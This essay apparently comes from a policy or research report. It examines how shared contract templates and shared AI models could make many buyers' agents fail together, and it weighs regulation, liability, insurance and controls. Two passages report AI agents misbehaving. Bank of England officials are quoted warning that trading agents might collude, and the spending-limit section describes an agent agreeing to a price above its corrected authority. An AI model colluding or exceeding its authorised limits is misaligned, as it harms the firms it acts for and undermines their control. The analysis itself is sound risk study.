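*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A shared drafting flaw fits none of these well, because the buyers' agents can all lose money without dealing with one another. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite Hammond and colleagues in pointing out that few tests exist for agents in groups.

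Hadfield and Koh expect agents' errors to be more correlated than people's, because companies will copy the same agent within and between firms. They explain that prices still reflect what people want if agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, and each buyer has little effect on prices, but may not if the agents all err in the same direction. For example, six thousand unwanted renewals would look like real demand for cartons, and a cardboard maker might expand because of them.

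Their example of correlated mistakes is the stock market crash of May 2010, which Reid and colleagues also cite as a case of programs destabilising a market. The crash is poor evidence for copied errors, because the programs involved were different and were reacting to one another's trades.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines British and European regulation and describes two new risks to whole systems. Agents with similar models and training data may settle on the same strategy without communicating, and many firms may depend on the same few suppliers. The paper also claims that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional, but the funds that lost money together in August 2007 had each chosen their shares without knowing how many rivals held them. The risk from agents may therefore be a faster form of an old problem.

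Reed and colleagues report that a British parliamentary committee has recommended AI stress tests for the financial sector by the end of 2026. A similar test for contracts could simulate one widely used clause failing everywhere on the same day, then check whether the payment companies could handle the refunds.

### The position of financial authorities

Financial authorities have become more specific about shared technology during 2026. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, called on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, whose 2017 speech began the phase-out of LIBOR, told firms and their technology suppliers in an August letter to the G20 to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across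 multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, 2026).

In research published on 18 November, the European Central Bank found that institutions using the same technology can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The same problem could arise with a contract if the seller used a model to draft it and the buyer used the same model to check it.

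A week later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that advances in AI were making the financial system more interconnected through shared technologies and providers. It added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. Sarah Breeden, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in June that trading agents reacting in unison could make prices more volatile and might need new regulation, according to Constantin (2026) in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. Jonathan Hall, another committee member, said in November that trading agents might also collude, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

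These warnings concern cyberattacks, outages and trading more than the terms of contracts. Some of the evidence behind them comes from surveys used in the European research. Surveys of which suppliers firms use measure concentration (H in the loss formula), but not the chance that the shared component contains a fault (p) or how often different models fail together.

A safeguard can also cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, summarises the committee's view that shutting down a shared service as a precaution could disrupt many firms at once.

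### Who pays for a shared error

The company best placed to fix a shared error often has little to lose from it. Software suppliers commonly use their standard terms to disclaim liability for losses their products cause, or to limit compensation to roughly what the customer paid. The law also tends to treat an agent's actions as those of its user. If a model misreads renewal clauses, its developer could correct the error for everyone, but thousands of buyers would bear the losses.

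Each buyer has little reason to look for the error. If the carton clause has a 1% chance of costing a buyer $500, the buyer should pay no more than $5 to have someone check it. For 6,000 buyers together, the expected loss is $30,000, which would justify a $2,000 legal review, but no buyer would pay for that review alone.

Reed and colleagues find a similar mismatch, in which the developer knows the model's weaknesses and the customer knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. They propose dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the regulated user still mainly responsible. They also describe a perverse incentive, in which a company that monitors its agents closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors them can plead ignorance. The first company to discover a faulty template might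 therefore keep quiet about it.

Making suppliers pay for errors would encourage them to check their templates, but it could also reduce the number of good ones. A charity that publishes free clauses earns nothing from them and might withdraw them if one error could lead to 6,000 claims.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two other options. Governments could require anyone whose agent makes contracts to register it under the name of a person or company legally responsible for it. But few liability rules make people pay for events they could not have foreseen or prevented. Alternatively, the law could treat agents as legal persons with assets that a court can seize. Those assets might cover one buyer's claim against a seller's agent, but they would soon run out if thousands of buyers claimed at once.

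They also ask whether an agent that breaks a contract by accident should be permanently blacklisted. Under such a rule, a single misreading could blacklist every agent that runs on the same model in the same week.

### Whether insurers can cover identical claims

Insurance works best when few customers claim at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 buyers for a year, each with a 1% chance of losing $500. Its average payout is $50,000, or $5 per buyer, whether the buyers use separate templates or the same one. With separate templates, claims will rarely exceed $65,000. With a single template, the insurer needs $5 million ready in case a shared error leads everyone to claim. If keeping that money available costs 8% a year, the insurer has to charge each buyer about $45, made up of $5 for average claims and $40 for the reserve.

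The premium falls if the insurer can spread the risk over many unrelated templates. With 100 such groups, each using its own template, $25 million would cover all claims in all but about one year in 1,900, and the premium would be about $7. This works only if the errors are independent, so it would not protect the insurer against a model that misread all 100 templates.

In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they would not normally pay for unwanted cartons. The exclusions show that insurers wanted a way to avoid generative AI claims, but they do not measure how often agents fail together.

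The exclusions are also a shared template. If a court interpreted "generative artificial intelligence" narrowly, every insurer using that wording could have to pay claims it thought it had excluded, much as British insurers did after the Covid-19 test case.

### Controls for agreements between agents

Reid and colleagues list controls for organisations to choose from and leave each organisation to weigh the costs. The table covers the controls most relevant to shared contract terms. It also covers escrow, in which a neutral party holds the payment until the deal is complete, and a dispute procedure that treats silence as approval.

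| Control | Source of error it addresses | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Drafting flaws and shared misreadings, if the reviewer notices them | The buyer, or an agent's developer for all its customers | Staff time and slower purchases |
| Cancellation period | Any of the three, if someone notices the problem before the period ends | The platform or a legislature | Sellers have to wait before they ship goods or spend the money |
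| Escrow | Any of the three, while the neutral party still holds the money | A payment company or another neutral party | Fees and money tied up |
| Spending limit | Any of the three, but it only reduces the loss | The buyer, or a payment company across many buyers | Some useful purchases don't go through |
| Silence as approval | Drafting flaws and misreadings that the affected party notices in time | The platform or a dispute service | Anyone who misses the deadline loses the right to object |

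**Human approval.** A common rule is that a person must approve purchases that are irreversible or above a certain value. Most such limits would let the $500 carton orders through unchecked. Reviewing each of the 6,000 orders for ten minutes would take 1,000 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost $30,000. That equals the expected loss, so the reviews would at best break even, and only if they caught every flaw. Reed and colleagues also warn that people may end up approving whatever the AI suggests. It would be cheaper for the agent's developer to have one lawyer read the template carefully on behalf of all the buyers.

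**Cancellation periods** help only if someone discovers the error before they end. A 14-day period that started with the order would end on 15 March for the first carton buyers, more than two weeks before the unwanted renewal. The period would have to start with the renewal instead, and the new clause would have to specify this or it would repeat the original mistake. Cancellation periods also offer little protection when a court reinterprets a clause, because rulings often come years after a purchase.

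**Escrow.** If a payment company held the money for 14 days after each renewal, a surge of complaints could stop the payments before the platform received them. With 200 renewals a day, the company would hold $1.4 million at any time. At 8% a year, the delay would cost the platform about $1.50 per order. However, the rule for releasing the money is also a shared term. If it only required the platform to show that the 30 days had passed, the platform would count them from the order and collect every payment.

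**Spending limits.** A buyer's spending limit restricts that buyer's loss but not the number of buyers who lose money. A payment company could limit the total that all agents commit under a new clause until the first orders are complete, similar to a staged software release. An agent also has to check its limit again before agreeing to a price. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

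Some blockchain services treat silence as approval, accepting a claim as true unless someone disputes it within a set time. This saves work because nobody has to judge the undisputed claims, and it works well if at least one party is paying attention. It fails when agents share a misreading that keeps them all from objecting. Suppose the carton platform announces on 1 April that each renewal becomes final unless the buyer objects within 48 hours. Agents that have already scheduled a cancellation for 9 April may see no reason to reply. The platform would then record thousands of renewals as approved. Requiring the buyer's explicit consent would be safer for an unexpected charge.

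Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of licensing agents for certain kinds of work, or allowing them to trade only through approved protocols and platforms. Regulators could then monitor transactions and spot a surge of disputes sooner. But this would push more agents towards the same few texts, and developers who trained their models to pass the same licensing test might give them the same weaknesses.

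### Writing new terms for every deal

A more radical proposal is to stop sharing contract texts and have a language model write new terms for each deal. The terms could fit the buyer better. For example, a model told that the carton buyers wanted only an option on a second batch could make renewal depend on their consent.

Different wording doesn't guarantee independent errors, though. Suppose one model writes 10,000 contracts, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, and the correlation between the flaws is 0.5. By the loss formula, the standard deviation of the number of flawed contracts is about 704, compared with 995 for a single template. Replacing the template with 10,000 different texts therefore reduces the standard deviation by less than a third.

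The main objection to new wording is that it has no settled meaning. Parties using a freshly written clause could not rely on past rulings, such as the one on New York's choice-of-law phrase. A court might also give weight to unintended differences in wording, as happened with Argentina's bonds. A single protocol, like the one used for derivatives, could not easily amend all the contracts.

Small purchases rarely reach a court, so settled meanings matter less for them. They are more important in clauses that decide which law applies or who hears a dispute, because a buyer needs those clauses most when a deal has gone wrong. A contract could keep standard wording for such clauses and let the model fill in the details of the deal. For the carton buyers, the most useful detail would be an exact cancellation date, which would remove any doubt about when the 30 days begin.
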